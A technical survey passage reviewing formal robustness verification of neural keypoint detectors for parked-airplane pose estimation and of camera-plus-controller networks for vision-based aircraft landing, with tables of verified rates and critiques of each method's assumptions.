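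The factor κ is a safety margin. PnP is nonlinear, so the true pose error can exceed the linear estimate, and a κ above 1 shrinks the box to compensate. Since every εᵢ is proportional to α, the box depends only on the ratio α/κ. Setting both to 1.5 gives the same box as setting both to 1, but the pose tolerance is looser (30 m instead of 20 m along the line of sight) and leaves more room for error in the linear estimate.

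### Pooling the heatmap

The verifier now has to prove that each keypoint stays inside its box. Luo and colleagues turn this into a classification problem by dividing the heatmap into rectangular patches and averaging the scores in each one (average pooling). If a keypoint's allowance is d pixels in some direction, the patch width and the stride (the distance from one patch to the next) are both 2d + 1 pixels in that direction. An allowance of 2 pixels each way gives patches of 5 × 5 pixels.

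Adding empty rows and columns at the edge of the heatmap centres a patch on the true keypoint. For example, if patches are 5 columns wide and the keypoint is in column 34, four columns of padding on the left move it to column 38, the middle of the patch that spans columns 36 to 40. The padding depends on the keypoint's true location, so every image needs labelled keypoints.

The patch centred on the true keypoint then contains exactly the acceptable locations, and the verifier must prove that this patch has a higher average than every other patch. This is the same check used for a classifier, with patches as the labels. Averaging is linear, so it adds no over-approximation to a zonotope. Averaging over 5 × 5 patches also reduces a 64 × 64 heatmap to a grid of about 13 × 13, which cuts the number of inequalities for 23 keypoints from about 94,000 to about 3,900.

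Each keypoint has its own allowances, so each heatmap has its own patch size. The verified network therefore splits its output into 23 channels, pools each one separately and joins the results into one list, so a single run can check all the keypoints. The user can also exempt a keypoint, such as an outlier. The proof then doesn't bound that keypoint's error, so it no longer guarantees the pose tolerance if PnP still uses the keypoint.

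The verifier was ModelVerification.jl, a toolbox that accepts convex hulls as input and, like Venus, splits any problem that its first bounds cannot decide.

### Verified rates

The table gives the results for the small network with κ = 1. The rates are shares of the seed images whose pose error was acceptable before any change, and the times are averages per image on a server with 48 processor cores and four graphics cards.

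| Change to the image | Proved, α = 1 | Time | Proved, α = 1.5 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 objects beside the airplane | 55.0% | 38 s | 88.5% | 12 s |
| 3 objects beside it | 55.8% | 63 s | 88.5% | 17 s |
| 4 objects beside it | 55.3% | 73 s | 85.5% | 23 s |
| 2 objects overlapping the airplane | 42.2% | 82 s | 74.1% | 31 s |
| 3 objects overlapping it | 36.7% | 88 s | 65.1% | 48 s |
| 4 objects overlapping it | 28.0% | 109 s | 50.4% | 60 s |
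| Contrast ±0.05% | 57.0% | 80 s | 91.5% | 15 s |
| Contrast ±0.5% | 56.5% | 89 s | 90.5% | 20 s |
| Contrast ±1% | 56.0% | 176 s | 87.4% | 49 s |
| Brightness ±1 grey level | 57.0% | 135 s | 91.5% | 33 s |
| Brightness ±2 grey levels | 56.0% | 223 s | 88.5% | 65 s |

The times vary a lot from image to image, and in many rows the standard deviation is larger than the average. With κ = 1.5, the rates at α = 1 fall to between 11% and 17%. The rates at α = 1.5 are close to the table's α = 1 column (e.g. 55.6% for two objects beside the airplane), as expected if only the ratio of α to κ matters.

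Extra objects beside the airplane hardly change the rates, while extra objects on top of it lower them sharply. Luo and colleagues conclude that the network is good at suppressing disturbances outside the airplane. This is plausible, but a harder verification problem would produce the same pattern, because objects on the airplane affect more of the scores that matter and so loosen the verifier's bounds. The study doesn't report an empirical rate, which would help separate real failures from those caused only by loose bounds.

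The most puzzling figure in the table is the 57.0% for a contrast change of 0.05%. This change alters a pixel by at most 0.13 grey levels, so a network that gives an acceptable pose on the original image should almost always give one on the altered image. Yet the proof fails for 43% of the images, and making the change 20 times larger raises the failure rate by only one percentage point.

The likely explanation is that most of these images fail the keypoint check even without perturbation. An image is eligible if its *pose* error is within the tolerance, but the proof requires each *keypoint* to be within its own box. If the detector put both ends of the marking 8 pixels too far right, the image would be eligible, but its keypoints would be outside their boxes. Luo and colleagues don't report how many unperturbed images pass the keypoint check, a figure that would settle the question.

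In another experiment, they drew 15 million random pose errors from within the tolerance and projected the keypoints for each. At α = 1 and κ = 1, all 46 coordinates stayed inside the box in only about 460 cases, or 0.003%. A real change of pose moves all the keypoints together, as the 8-pixel shift did, and the box excludes nearly all such movements. Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to treating the keypoints separately and say that one can't conclude anything about the pose from a failed proof. Luo and Liu later got much higher rates on the same airplane by checking the keypoints jointly.

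So the α = 1 column probably reflects the loss from using boxes more than the robustness of the network. The α = 1.5 column is less affected, but its tolerance is very wide. An error of 30 m is about 40% of the length of a 777-300ER, and 15° is a large error in an airplane's heading. Whether that is good enough depends on the task, which the study doesn't specify.

The brightness and contrast tests are also milder than Boeing's earlier ones, in which Kouvaros and colleagues proved results for brightness shifts of about 13 grey levels (assuming the usual pixel scale) and contrast changes of 5%, while allowing no keypoint movement. The networks and images differ too much for a direct comparison, but the airplane study's advance is that it covers occlusions and links keypoint tolerance to pose tolerance.

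The team tested the ResNet-18 only on small squares of random pixels, with κ = 1 and α = 1.5. Each hull had four altered images, each with one 3 × 3 square. With the squares away from the airplane, the verified rate was 93.5% and the proofs took about 5 minutes per image. With each square centred on a keypoint, the rate was 94.0% and the proofs took about 26 minutes per image.

The occlusions here are much smaller, so these rates don't show that the larger network resists occlusion better than the small one. The 3 × 3 square covers 9 of the network's 65,536 input pixels if the team placed it in the network's input, and less than one if they placed it in the full-size image. The result does show that the method can run on a network of 12 million parameters. Simplifying the network first can also reduce the computation. *Enhancing Certifiable Semantic Robustness* (2025) prunes neurons to make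 keypoint detectors easier to certify under brightness and contrast changes, and reports better certification results and faster verification than the methods it compares against.

### Lopsided heatmaps

The verifier's proof covers the pooled network, but the robot runs the original one, which applies a softmax and then takes the highest cell or the weighted average. Luo and colleagues prove that the pooled network picks the correct patch if and only if the original network's keypoint is within its allowance. Their proof assumes that the heatmap has a single peak and is symmetric around it, both horizontally and vertically.

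Under that assumption, the patch whose centre lies closest to the peak has the highest average. If that patch is centred on the true keypoint, the peak is at most d pixels from the true location. Symmetry also puts the weighted average exactly at the peak, because values on either side cancel. The proof therefore covers both ways of reading the heatmap.

Without symmetry, the pooled network can pass the check while the real detector fails it. Take one row of nine scores, with the true keypoint in column 5 and an allowance of 1 pixel, so that the patches are three columns wide:

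0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1

The averages are 0.20, 0.67 and 0.40. The middle patch has the highest, so the verifier reports success. But the highest single score is in column 7, two pixels from the true keypoint and outside the allowance. The verifier's result is wrong even though the row has only one peak, because the scores rise slowly on one side and drop quickly on the other. This could easily happen if an object covered part of the area around a keypoint.

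Luo and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that training pushes each heatmap towards a symmetric bump centred on the keypoint, so a well-trained network should produce something close to one. They also measured the shapes of the ResNet-18's heatmaps on 3,000 seed images and 4,000 altered ones. Skewness was close to zero, the mean was close to both the median and the peak, and the middle half of each distribution was narrow compared with the 256-pixel width of the grid.

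This is good evidence that the heatmaps are roughly symmetric on the measured images. But a worst-case proof needs the assumption to hold for every image in the perturbation set. The altered images are only the corners of the hulls, and the claimed guarantee also covers the infinitely many blends between them. A network is not linear, so well-shaped heatmaps at two corners don't guarantee a well-shaped one halfway between them. And the measurements come from the ResNet-18, while all the results for pasted objects, brightness and contrast come from the small network.

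The assumption can't hold exactly. A softmax gives every cell a positive value, so a heatmap can be exactly symmetric around its peak only if the peak is in the middle of the grid, and a grid with 64 or 256 columns has no middle column. In practice, the values far from the peak may be so small that this has no effect. But the theorem covers only exact symmetry and gives no bound on how far the keypoint could move if the symmetry is slightly off.

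### How wrong the linear PnP step can be

Even if the keypoints are inside their boxes, the pose error can exceed its tolerance, because the linear estimate can understate the error. If both ends of the marking move inwards by their full allowance of 5 pixels, the marking spans 40 pixels instead of 50. The linear estimate of the distance error is then 20 m, exactly the limit. But the true distance for 40 pixels is 5000/40 = 125 m, an error of 25 m.

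Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the polytope is an approximation and argue, correctly, that it improves as the tolerance gets smaller. They offer κ as protection. With κ = 1.5, each end of the marking has an allowance of 3 whole pixels, and the worst distance error is about 14 m, safely under 20 m. But the method doesn't determine how large κ has to be for a given image.

They also tested the boxes by sampling. For each of 3,000 images, they picked 5,000 random corners of the box, where every coordinate is off by its full allowance in a random direction, and ran PnP on each. They call the share of samples with an acceptable pose "probabilistic soundness". With κ = 1, it was 100% at α = 0.5, 99.90% at α = 1, 99.66% at α = 1.5 and 98.83% at α = 2. At α = 1.5, about 51,000 of the 15 million samples gave an unacceptable pose. Raising κ to 1.5 reduces that number to about 1,700, but it also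 lowers the verified rate for two objects beside the airplane from 88.5% to 55.6%.

Luo and colleagues conclude from these figures that a successful proof means the pose estimate is robust "with high probability". That probability applies to random corners of a box, and there are two reasons to doubt that it applies to real errors.

Random corners are a mild test. A box in 46 dimensions has about 70 trillion corners, and for each pose number the linear estimate is largest at two of them, where all 46 errors push the number in the same direction. At a random corner, most of the errors cancel. If every coordinate contributed equally, the typical error would be only about 15% of the worst case, so it is a little alarming that any samples failed. In some images, a few keypoints may dominate the pose, the linear estimate may be badly wrong, or PnP may have stopped at a different local minimum.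 The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

The other is that a network's errors may not be random. A network that places every keypoint slightly too close to the centre of the airplane makes the airplane look smaller and further away. All the errors push the distance estimate in the same direction, and random signs almost never produce this pattern. A better test would run PnP on the 12 corners with the largest linear estimates, two for each pose number. This would take far less computation than testing 5,000 random corners per image, but it still wouldn't be a proof.

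A strict guarantee would require proving a limit on the difference between PnP and its linear estimate over the whole box, and counting that difference as part of the pose error. This is easy for the marking, because distance has an exact formula, and counting the difference reduces the allowance from 5 whole pixels per end to 4. PnP with 23 keypoints has no such formula, and the proof would also have to rule out a jump to another local minimum.

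## The same airplane: checking 23 keypoints jointly (2026)

Suppose a task depends on two keypoints in the same row of an image. Let d₁ and d₂ be the detector's errors in pixels, counting movement to the right as positive. The task can tolerate a change of up to 2 pixels in the distance between the keypoints and an average shift of up to 4:

|d₁ − d₂| ≤ 2  and  |d₁ + d₂| / 2 ≤ 4

As with the runway marking in the previous section, separate allowances are much stricter than the task requires. The largest equal allowance is 1 pixel, because errors of +1 and −1 already change the distance by 2. A separate check therefore rejects a harmless shift of both keypoints by 3 pixels. The task's limits permit 43 pairs of whole-pixel errors, but the separate allowances permit only 9.

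Luo and Liu's March 2026 study checks the task's limits directly. It uses the same parked airplane, small network and blended images as Luo and colleagues, and repeats their separate check for comparison. Carnegie Mellon University's page for a Boeing-funded project, *Enhancing and Verifying the Robustness of Learning-based Systems*, lists the paper under the 2026 International Conference on Neuro-Symbolic Systems.

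### Heatmaps that change together

The method searches for a set of heatmaps that the network might produce and whose peaks break the pose limits. If a solver shows that no such heatmaps exist, the method certifies the image.

The search starts from a zonotope that contains every output the network can give for the perturbation set. The 23 heatmaps have 64 × 64 cells each, so the zonotope describes 94,208 scores. All the scores share the same coefficients, which record how the heatmaps change together.

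To see why this matters, take the two keypoints again and suppose that a single coefficient ε, between -1 and 1, controls both heatmaps. Only four cells have high scores:

First keypoint:  4.8 − ε at error 0,  5.2 + ε at error 2

Second keypoint:  5.2 − ε at error 1,  4.8 + ε at error 3

All other cells score between -1 and 1. The first keypoint's peak jumps from error 0 to error 2 when ε passes -0.2, and the second's jumps from error 1 to error 3 when ε passes 0.2. Each error can exceed 1 pixel, so the separate check fails. But as ε rises from -1 to 1, the pair of errors goes from (0, 1) to (2, 1) to (2, 3), and all three pairs are within the limits. The only combination outside the limits, (0, 3), would require ε to be both at most -0.2 and at least 0.2, which is impossible.

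### Building the program

Luo and Liu write this search as a mixed-integer linear program, the same kind of problem that Venus passed to its solver in the Boeing runway study. The unknowns are the zonotope's coefficients, the 46 keypoint errors (in whole pixels) and some variables that must be 0 or 1.

The errors have to break the pose limits. After the linear approximation of PnP, each of the six pose numbers has an upper and a lower limit, which gives 12 inequalities of the form pₖ · d ≤ bₖ, where d is the list of 46 errors. Breaking any one of them is enough. A linear program can't express "at least one" directly, so each inequality gets a switch rₖ that is 0 or 1:

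pₖ · d ≥ bₖ + η − Mₖ(1 − rₖ),  r₁ + … + r₁₂ ≥ 1

η is tiny (10⁻⁶ in Luo and Liu's worked example), and Mₖ is large enough that the first condition always holds when rₖ = 0. When rₖ = 1, the errors must exceed limit k. The second condition requires at least one rₖ to equal 1.

The errors also determine a cell in each heatmap, and the program needs that cell's score. Luo and Liu give every cell j a selection variable sⱼ that is 0 or 1. Exactly one cell per heatmap has sⱼ = 1, and another equation makes its position match the errors. The selected score is the sum of sⱼzⱼ over all cells, where zⱼ is the score of cell j.

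This sum multiplies unknowns by each other, which a linear program doesn't allow. So a new variable qⱼ replaces each product. If the zonotope shows that zⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, four linear conditions are enough:

lⱼsⱼ ≤ qⱼ ≤ uⱼsⱼ

zⱼ − uⱼ(1 − sⱼ) ≤ qⱼ ≤ zⱼ − lⱼ(1 − sⱼ)

The first line forces qⱼ = 0 when sⱼ = 0, and the second forces qⱼ = zⱼ when sⱼ = 1.

Finally, the selected cell has to be the heatmap's peak. The program requires this cell's score to be at least as high as that of every cell that appears in some acceptable combination of errors. It can skip the remaining cells because if one of them scored higher, the real peak would be at a location that no acceptable combination includes, which would also be a failure.

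### Removing cells that cannot win

For the airplane, the full program has about 94,200 variables that must be 0 or 1, 189,000 continuous variables and 661,000 constraints. Most of it is unnecessary because most cells can never be the peak. If the lowest possible score of one acceptable cell is at least as high as the highest possible score of another cell, the second cell can be dropped.

In the two-keypoint example, the four high-scoring cells always score at least 3.8 and the others at most 1, so each keypoint keeps two candidates. Of the four possible combinations, only (0, 3) breaks a limit. If the true location is the only candidate left for every keypoint, all the errors are zero and no search is needed.

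With four objects beside the airplane and the loosest tolerance, pruning reduces the average program to 53 binary variables and about 1,950 constraints. If 12 of those variables are the switches for the pose limits, about 41 remain for the 23 heatmaps, or fewer than two candidate cells per keypoint. With four objects on top of the airplane, many more cells could be the peak, so the average program has 818 binary variables and 12,700 constraints, and its size varies greatly from image to image.

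### What the solver's answer proves

If an image in the perturbation set led to unacceptable keypoint errors, its heatmaps would be in the zonotope, and selecting their peaks would satisfy every condition in the program. So if the solver proves that the program has no solution, no such image exists.

The reverse doesn't hold, because the zonotope may contain heatmaps that the network never produces. Suppose the band around a ReLU earlier in the network adds a second coefficient to the second keypoint's score at error 3, making it 4.8 + ε + ε₂. The program now has a solution at ε = -0.25 and ε₂ = 1. The first keypoint's peak is at error 0 (5.05 against 4.95) and the second's is at error 3 (5.55 against 5.45), which breaks the distance limit. But ε₂ only describes the slack in the band, and perhaps no image produces both values.

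Luo and Liu call such a solution a counterexample, although they note that a failed proof may come from the over-approximation. One could check whether a counterexample is real by running the network on the corresponding image. They don't report how many were real.

The joint check also drops the earlier method's assumption that every heatmap is symmetric around its peak. The earlier method needed that assumption because it averaged the scores over patches, whereas Luo and Liu compare individual cells. Their proof applies to software that takes the highest-scoring cell, but not to software that takes a weighted average, because the average of a lopsided heatmap can be far from its peak.

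### Objects beside the airplane

Luo and Liu pasted airport objects onto copies of 200 seed images, as in the earlier study, and used one to four altered copies in each perturbation set. The factor α again scales the pose limits. An image is eligible if the keypoints detected in the unaltered seed satisfy the joint limits. To measure the empirical rate, they ran the network on 100 random blends from each set and counted the image as a success only if all 100 results were acceptable.

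The table gives the results for one object beside the airplane.

| α | Rotation limit | Sideways limit | Distance limit | Eligible images | Empirical rate | Joint check | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | 4 m | 20 m | 200 | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 5° | 2 m | 10 m | 198 | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 2° | 0.8 m | 4 m | 190 | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1° | 0.4 m | 2 m | 97 | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

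At α = 1, the joint check verifies 199 of the 200 images and the separate check verifies 95. Both use the same network and perturbation sets, so nearly all the difference must come from checking the keypoints separately. More objects beside the airplane change the joint rate little, and with four of them it is still 97.0% at α = 1.

The separate check's drop to 0% at α = 0.5 is expected, because its allowances are in whole pixels. If the limits in the two-keypoint example are halved, an allowance of 1 pixel for each keypoint is too large and the next smaller allowance is 0, so both keypoints have to be exactly right. The joint limits still permit 13 pairs of errors, including a shift of both keypoints by 2 pixels. When Luo and colleagues sampled 15 million pose errors for the airplane at α = 0.5, only about 29 kept all the keypoints within their separate allowances.

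At α = 0.1, fewer than half of the 200 seed images are eligible, because the rest exceed the limits even before an object is pasted onto them. The 10.3% therefore represents 10 images, or 5% of the seed images. At this tolerance, the network's own accuracy is a serious obstacle that a better verifier can't remove.

Low resolution probably explains much of this. If the airplane is 74 m long and spans half the image width, one heatmap cell covers about 2.3 m. If the sideways estimate shifts by roughly the average shift of the 23 keypoints, a limit of 0.4 m allows an average shift of 0.17 cells. About four keypoints moving one cell to the same side would reach that limit. At α = 1, reaching the limit would take about forty such moves, or nearly two cells for every keypoint.

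The joint check is sometimes faster. With one object beside the airplane, it averaged 12 seconds per image at α = 1, compared with 8 for the separate check. At α = 0.1, it averaged 9 seconds, compared with 26. Luo and Liu explain that the joint check speeds up because most programs have a solution at strict tolerances, and finding a solution takes less time than proving there is none. The separate check slows down because smaller allowances mean smaller patches, so it has more of them to compare.

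### Objects on top of the airplane

The rates fall quickly when the objects cover part of the airplane. The test set also has fewer images with several objects, because the objects were placed at random and most missed the airplane.

| Objects on the airplane | Eligible images, α = 1 | Joint, α = 1 | Separate, α = 1 | Joint, α = 0.2 | Empirical, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 95.4% | 50.0% | 64.2% | 96.3% |
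| 2 | 192 | 77.1% | 41.1% | 43.6% | 96.7% |
| 3 | 157 | 64.3% | 33.1% | 30.4% | 96.0% |
| 4 | 126 | 51.6% | 31.0% | 20.9% | 89.0% |

Luo and Liu interpret the decline as a sign that the network concentrates on the airplane and is therefore more vulnerable to changes there. Their sampling gives little support for this at the loosest tolerance, α = 1. The empirical rate is 100% in all four rows, so 12,600 random blends with four objects produced no failures, yet the verifier could not prove 61 of the 126 images. Looser bounds would explain the decline at least as well as a weaker network.

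However, the sampling is weak evidence of robustness because it almost never tests the realistic cases, in which the object is solid. If the blends are drawn uniformly from a set made of five images, each sample has a 0.04% chance of giving one of the four altered images more than 90% of the weight. So 100 samples have only about a 4% chance of including a picture with a nearly solid object. Running the network on the four altered images themselves would take almost no extra time. Until someone does that, the share of truly robust images at α = 1 could be anywhere between 51.6% and 100%.

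Some of the verifier's slack may arise before the first layer. A zonotope is always symmetric around its centre, but the set of blends of three or more images generally isn't. For example, the blends of a seed image and two altered copies form a triangle. If the analysis starts from a zonotope around that triangle, it also covers images outside the perturbation set. With one altered copy, the set is a line segment, which a zonotope can represent exactly.

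These programs are also slow to solve. With four objects on the airplane at α = 1, the joint check took an average of 231 seconds per image, compared with 66 seconds for the separate check. At α = 0.1, the joint check averaged 151 seconds and the separate check 104 seconds.

### Very small changes in brightness and contrast

Luo and Liu also repeated the earlier study's brightness and contrast tests. A person would be unlikely to notice any of these changes.

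| Change | Joint, α = 1 | Joint, α = 0.5 | Joint, α = 0.2 | Joint, α = 0.1 | Empirical, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast ±0.05% | 99.5% | 100% | 75.3% | 11.3% | 94.8% |
| Contrast ±0.5% | 99.5% | 100% | 72.1% | 10.3% | 91.8% |
| Contrast ±1% | 99.5% | 100% | 64.7% | 8.2% | 84.5% |
| Brightness ±1 level | 99.5% | 100% | 72.1% | 10.3% | 93.8% |
| Brightness ±2 levels | 99.0% | 100% | 63.7% | 7.2% | 88.6% |

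The first row helps explain why Luo and colleagues failed to prove 43% of their images under the same tiny contrast change in the earlier study. In Luo and Liu's repeat, checking the keypoints separately proves 55.5% of images at α = 1, while checking them jointly proves 99.5%. The earlier failures therefore came almost entirely from the separate checks.

The average times ranged from 19 seconds for the smallest contrast change to 72 seconds for the larger brightness change. As before, the separate check proved nothing at α = 0.5 or below.

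### The gap at strict tolerances

With one object beside the airplane and α = 0.1, sampling finds no failure in 86 of the 97 eligible images, but the joint check proves only 10. The perturbation set here is a line segment, which 100 random points cover fairly densely. Sampling may have missed failures on a few short stretches, but these are unlikely to account for 76 images, so nearly all of the gap is probably slack in the verification.

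Luo and Liu blame the over-approximation of the reachable set and propose to work on tighter sets. An obvious candidate is the star set, which is like a zonotope but allows extra linear conditions on the coefficients. *NNV* (2020) describes zonotopes as very fast but much more conservative than star sets. For a ReLU whose input lies in [-1, 1], a zonotope uses a band between two parallel lines, which has an area of 1. A star set can use the triangle bounded by y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, which has an area of 0.5. The extra conditions are linear, so Luo and Liu's program could accept them without a change of method.

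At least part of the software already exists. *ModelVerification.jl* (Wei, Marzari and colleagues, 2024) presents the toolbox used in both airplane studies, which supports star sets as well as zonotopes and can split the perturbation set to reduce the slack. In one test, Wei and colleagues pasted a black 6 × 6 square onto 100 small photographs and checked whether two image classifiers kept the same label. The toolbox reached a definite answer for every image with both networks, proving that the label stayed the same for 54 images with one and 72 with the other. However, these networks were about a fifth of the size of the airplane network, and a single label is much easier to check than 23 linked keypoints.

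At α = 0.1, Luo and Liu's joint check took only about 9 seconds per image with one object beside the airplane, even though most of the proofs failed. This suggests the tool subdivided little before it stopped. Cutting each line segment into 100 pieces would take around 15 minutes per image at the same speed, which is feasible for a test set of this size.

However, the contrast results suggest that cutting the set into pieces may not help much. Reducing the contrast change from 1% to 0.05% raises the verified rate at α = 0.1 only from 8.2% to 11.3%, even though the zonotope for the smaller change should already be tiny.

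Near-ties between cells could explain part of this. When a keypoint lies almost halfway between two cells, their scores are nearly equal, and even a little slack makes it impossible to prove which is higher. At strict tolerances, a few such keypoints are enough to break a limit. Many eligible images may also be so close to a limit that one uncertain cell prevents certification. A useful test, which Luo and Liu don't report, would be to run the joint check on the unaltered seed image alone. The zonotope is then a single point, so the check should certify every eligible image except those with exact ties. If it didn't, the problem would lie in the program or its numerical precision, and tighter reachable sets wouldn't fix it.

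### Errors that cancel only in the linear estimate

Luo and Liu's theorem guarantees that the keypoint errors stay within the joint limits. It doesn't guarantee that the pose error stays within its limits in degrees and metres, because the joint limits still come from the linear approximation of PnP. The joint check relies on that approximation more heavily than the separate check did.

The reason is that the 23 keypoints have 46 coordinate errors, but the pose has only six numbers. At least 40 independent patterns of error therefore have no effect on the pose in the linear estimate, and under the joint limits only the image bounds restrict their size. Separate allowances rule out the large versions of these patterns by capping each keypoint's movement.

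The linear estimate can miss a large pose error. Suppose a flat square target faces the camera, is small compared with its distance and measures 40 × 40 pixels in the image. The detector misplaces each corner by 3 pixels horizontally and 3 pixels vertically, so that the target appears 46 pixels wide and 34 pixels high. In the linear estimate, these errors cancel and none of the six pose numbers changes. But a real PnP solver can fit the four points very well with a target that is tilted by about 42° and 13% closer to the camera.

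An airplane isn't flat, so the effect is probably weaker. Pruning also leaves few candidate cells for most keypoints, which limits how far they can move in practice. But the joint limits themselves don't exclude such errors. The safety factor κ from the earlier study wouldn't either, because a pattern whose estimated effect is zero stays within the limits even after they are divided by 1.5.

A simple remedy would be to keep the joint limits and also limit how far each keypoint can move, for example to 3 cells in any direction. These conditions are linear, so the same program could check them. They would keep the errors in a region where the linear estimate is more accurate, while still allowing the keypoints to shift together. A strict guarantee on the pose would still need a proven bound on the linearisation error.

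## Aircraft landing with a modelled camera: estimators built to be verified (2022-2026)

The runway and parked-airplane studies all alter a recorded photograph, so their proofs do not cover camera movement. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) starts instead from a set of aircraft positions. It gives an explicit formula for how the camera turns a position into an image, so a verifier can analyze every image those positions can produce. Santa Cruz and Shoukry, of the University of California, Irvine, began with a landing controller and moved on to a position estimator in 2023 and a trained pose network in 2026.

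A proof of this kind covers camera movement directly, but it applies to a real camera only if real images match the formula. The formula describes very simple images of bright shapes on a dark background, with every pixel either 0 or 1.

### Drawing a runway with ReLUs

The 2022 study describes the aircraft by its pitch, sideways position, altitude and distance along the runway. It models the runway as two edge lines, 40 m apart and 3,000 m long. A pixel is 1 if an edge line passes through it and 0 otherwise.

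Santa Cruz and Shoukry wanted to write this camera as a ReLU network so that existing verifiers could analyse it. But projection divides by depth, and a ReLU network can only compute piecewise-linear functions. They therefore change coordinates, describing the aircraft's state by the two image points where the ends of a runway edge appear, (ζ₁, ζ₂) and (ζ₃, ζ₄), instead of in metres. The division then happens in the change of coordinates, outside the network.

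The network's job is to draw the line between the two points. For each pixel, it checks whether the line crosses any of the pixel's four sides. Suppose a side runs from corner A to corner B. The line crosses it if A and B lie on opposite sides of the runway edge, and the two ends of the runway edge lie on opposite sides of the line through A and B. For corner A, the sign of this expression shows on which side of the runway edge it lies:

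(ζ₃ − ζ₁)A_y − (ζ₄ − ζ₂)Aₓ + ζ₅,  with ζ₅ = ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃

A's coordinates are constants, so the expression is linear once the network receives ζ₅ as a fifth input. To compare the signs of a and b, the network computes |a| + |b| − |a + b|. This is 0 for a = 3 and b = 2, but 4 for a = 3 and b = −2. The network computes each absolute value with two ReLUs, as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The whole test takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway edge, or about 35,000 for both edges in a 16 × 16 image.

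Supplying ζ₅ separately makes the verification result somewhat looser, though still sound. If a verifier lets all five inputs vary independently within a box, it also covers values of ζ₅ that no runway edge could produce.

More seriously, Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that the network produces the same images as the pinhole camera, which can't be exactly true. A ReLU network's output changes continuously, while a pixel in a 0-or-1 image jumps as soon as the edge enters it. In the example above, the sign test gives 4, and that value would shrink gradually to 0 as b approached 0. A proof using this network therefore applies to a controller that receives graded values. It carries over to a real black-and-white image only if someone accounts for the difference.

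### From images to a flight path

The controller is a small ReLU network with two layers of 128 neurons, trained to imitate example landings. It takes an image and outputs a pitch rate. Santa Cruz and Shoukry connect it to the camera network to form a single network that maps the aircraft's state to a pitch rate.

They want to prove a property of the flight over time, for example that the aircraft never enters an unsafe region, which verifiers for neural networks can't check. They therefore divide the state space into 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells, each one pixel wide in three of the image coordinates. From the centre of each cell, they compute where the aircraft will be 0.1 seconds later. They then add a margin for the other states in the cell, which start in slightly different places and may receive slightly different commands. This shows which cells the aircraft could enter next. A model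 checker then explores every possible path through the cells, looking for one that reaches the unsafe region.

The margin depends on how much the command can vary within a cell, which is hard to compute exactly. So they work backwards. They assume that the command differs from the one at the centre by at most μ, and raise μ step by step to find the largest value for which the model checker still finds the flight safe. This was 1.1 radians per second. It remains to prove, for every cell Ξᵢ with centre cᵢ, that

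‖N(ζ) − N(cᵢ)‖ ≤ 1.1  for every ζ in Ξᵢ

where N is the combined network. This is an ordinary robustness property of the kind the earlier sections describe, and they check it with an existing verifier called PeregriNN.

Building and checking the cell model took 2,000 seconds for μ = 0.1 and 7,000 seconds for μ = 1.1. PeregriNN then took 76 seconds per cell on average. At that rate, all 4,096 cells would take about three and a half days on one machine. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the controller is safe, though they plot running times for only 100 random cells and cells 1 to 500.

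The experiment uses a narrow definition of "safe". The unsafe region is a single state, 800 m along the runway axis at an altitude of 200 m with a pitch of 1 radian (57°). The model checker checks only 20 steps ahead, which is 2 seconds or 50 m of flight at the assumed speed of 25 m/s, while the landing shown in the study takes about 1,000 steps. The framework can express more useful properties, such as that the aircraft eventually touches down with zero pitch or never passes the end of the runway, but the experiment doesn't test them.

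The method is sound but not complete. Santa Cruz and Shoukry list the lack of image noise and poor scaling to more pixels as limitations. The aircraft model also has constant speed, no wind and no sideways motion. But unlike the airplane studies, the work follows the effect of an image through the controller and back to the next image.

### Mixed monotonicity

Working with a whole region of aircraft states requires bounds on the projection formula and on every pixel. Interval arithmetic loses precision when the same quantity appears twice, as in the x − x example in the first section, and this also happens in projection.

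Suppose a level camera is 20 m above the ground and has a focal length of 250 pixels. A point on the ground Z metres ahead appears 5000/Z pixels below the horizon. A 100 m marking that begins at distance Z therefore has an image height of

g(Z) = 5000/Z − 5000/(Z + 100)

For Z between 100 m and 120 m, interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately. The first lies in [41.7, 50] and the second in [22.7, 25], so the difference lies in [16.7, 27.3]. But the marking looks shorter the further away it is, so the extremes occur at the smallest and largest values of Z, which gives the exact range, [18.9, 25].

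Mixed monotonicity generalises this shortcut to functions of many variables that may rise in some and fall in others. The version used here comes from *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021). The method first bounds the derivative of each output with respect to each input. If an output can only rise with an input, its minimum is at the input's lower end and its maximum at the upper end, and if it can only fall, the reverse is true. Evaluating the function at two opposite corners of the input box is therefore enough to find both.

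Sometimes a derivative can have either sign. Take the sideways image position u = 250X/Z, for a point between 1 m left and 3 m right of the camera's axis, at a depth of 95 to 105 m. Moving away shifts the point left if it is on the right, and right if it is on the left. The derivative with respect to Z lies in [-0.083, 0.028]. Its midpoint is negative, so Meyer's method treats u as falling with Z and evaluates it at two corners:

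X = −1, Z = 105 gives −2.38;  X = 3, Z = 95 gives 7.89

The method then widens the bounds to account for the sign it ignored. The derivative can be at most 0.028 in the wrong direction over a range of 10 m, which adds 0.28 on each side and gives [-2.66, 8.17]. The true range is [-2.63, 7.89]. Plain interval arithmetic is exact for this formula because X and Z each appear only once. Neither method is always better, but one can compute both and keep the overlap.

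*Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (2023) states the same result for any function with a bounded derivative. This class includes projection, as long as the depth stays away from zero, but not a step from 0 to 1. Meyer also lists the binary step as an exception because its derivative is undefined at the jump.

### Finding the runway among other objects

*Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) uses these bounds to build a position estimator. It represents the image as I = Iᵣ + Iₙ, where Iᵣ shows only the runway and Iₙ contains everything else.

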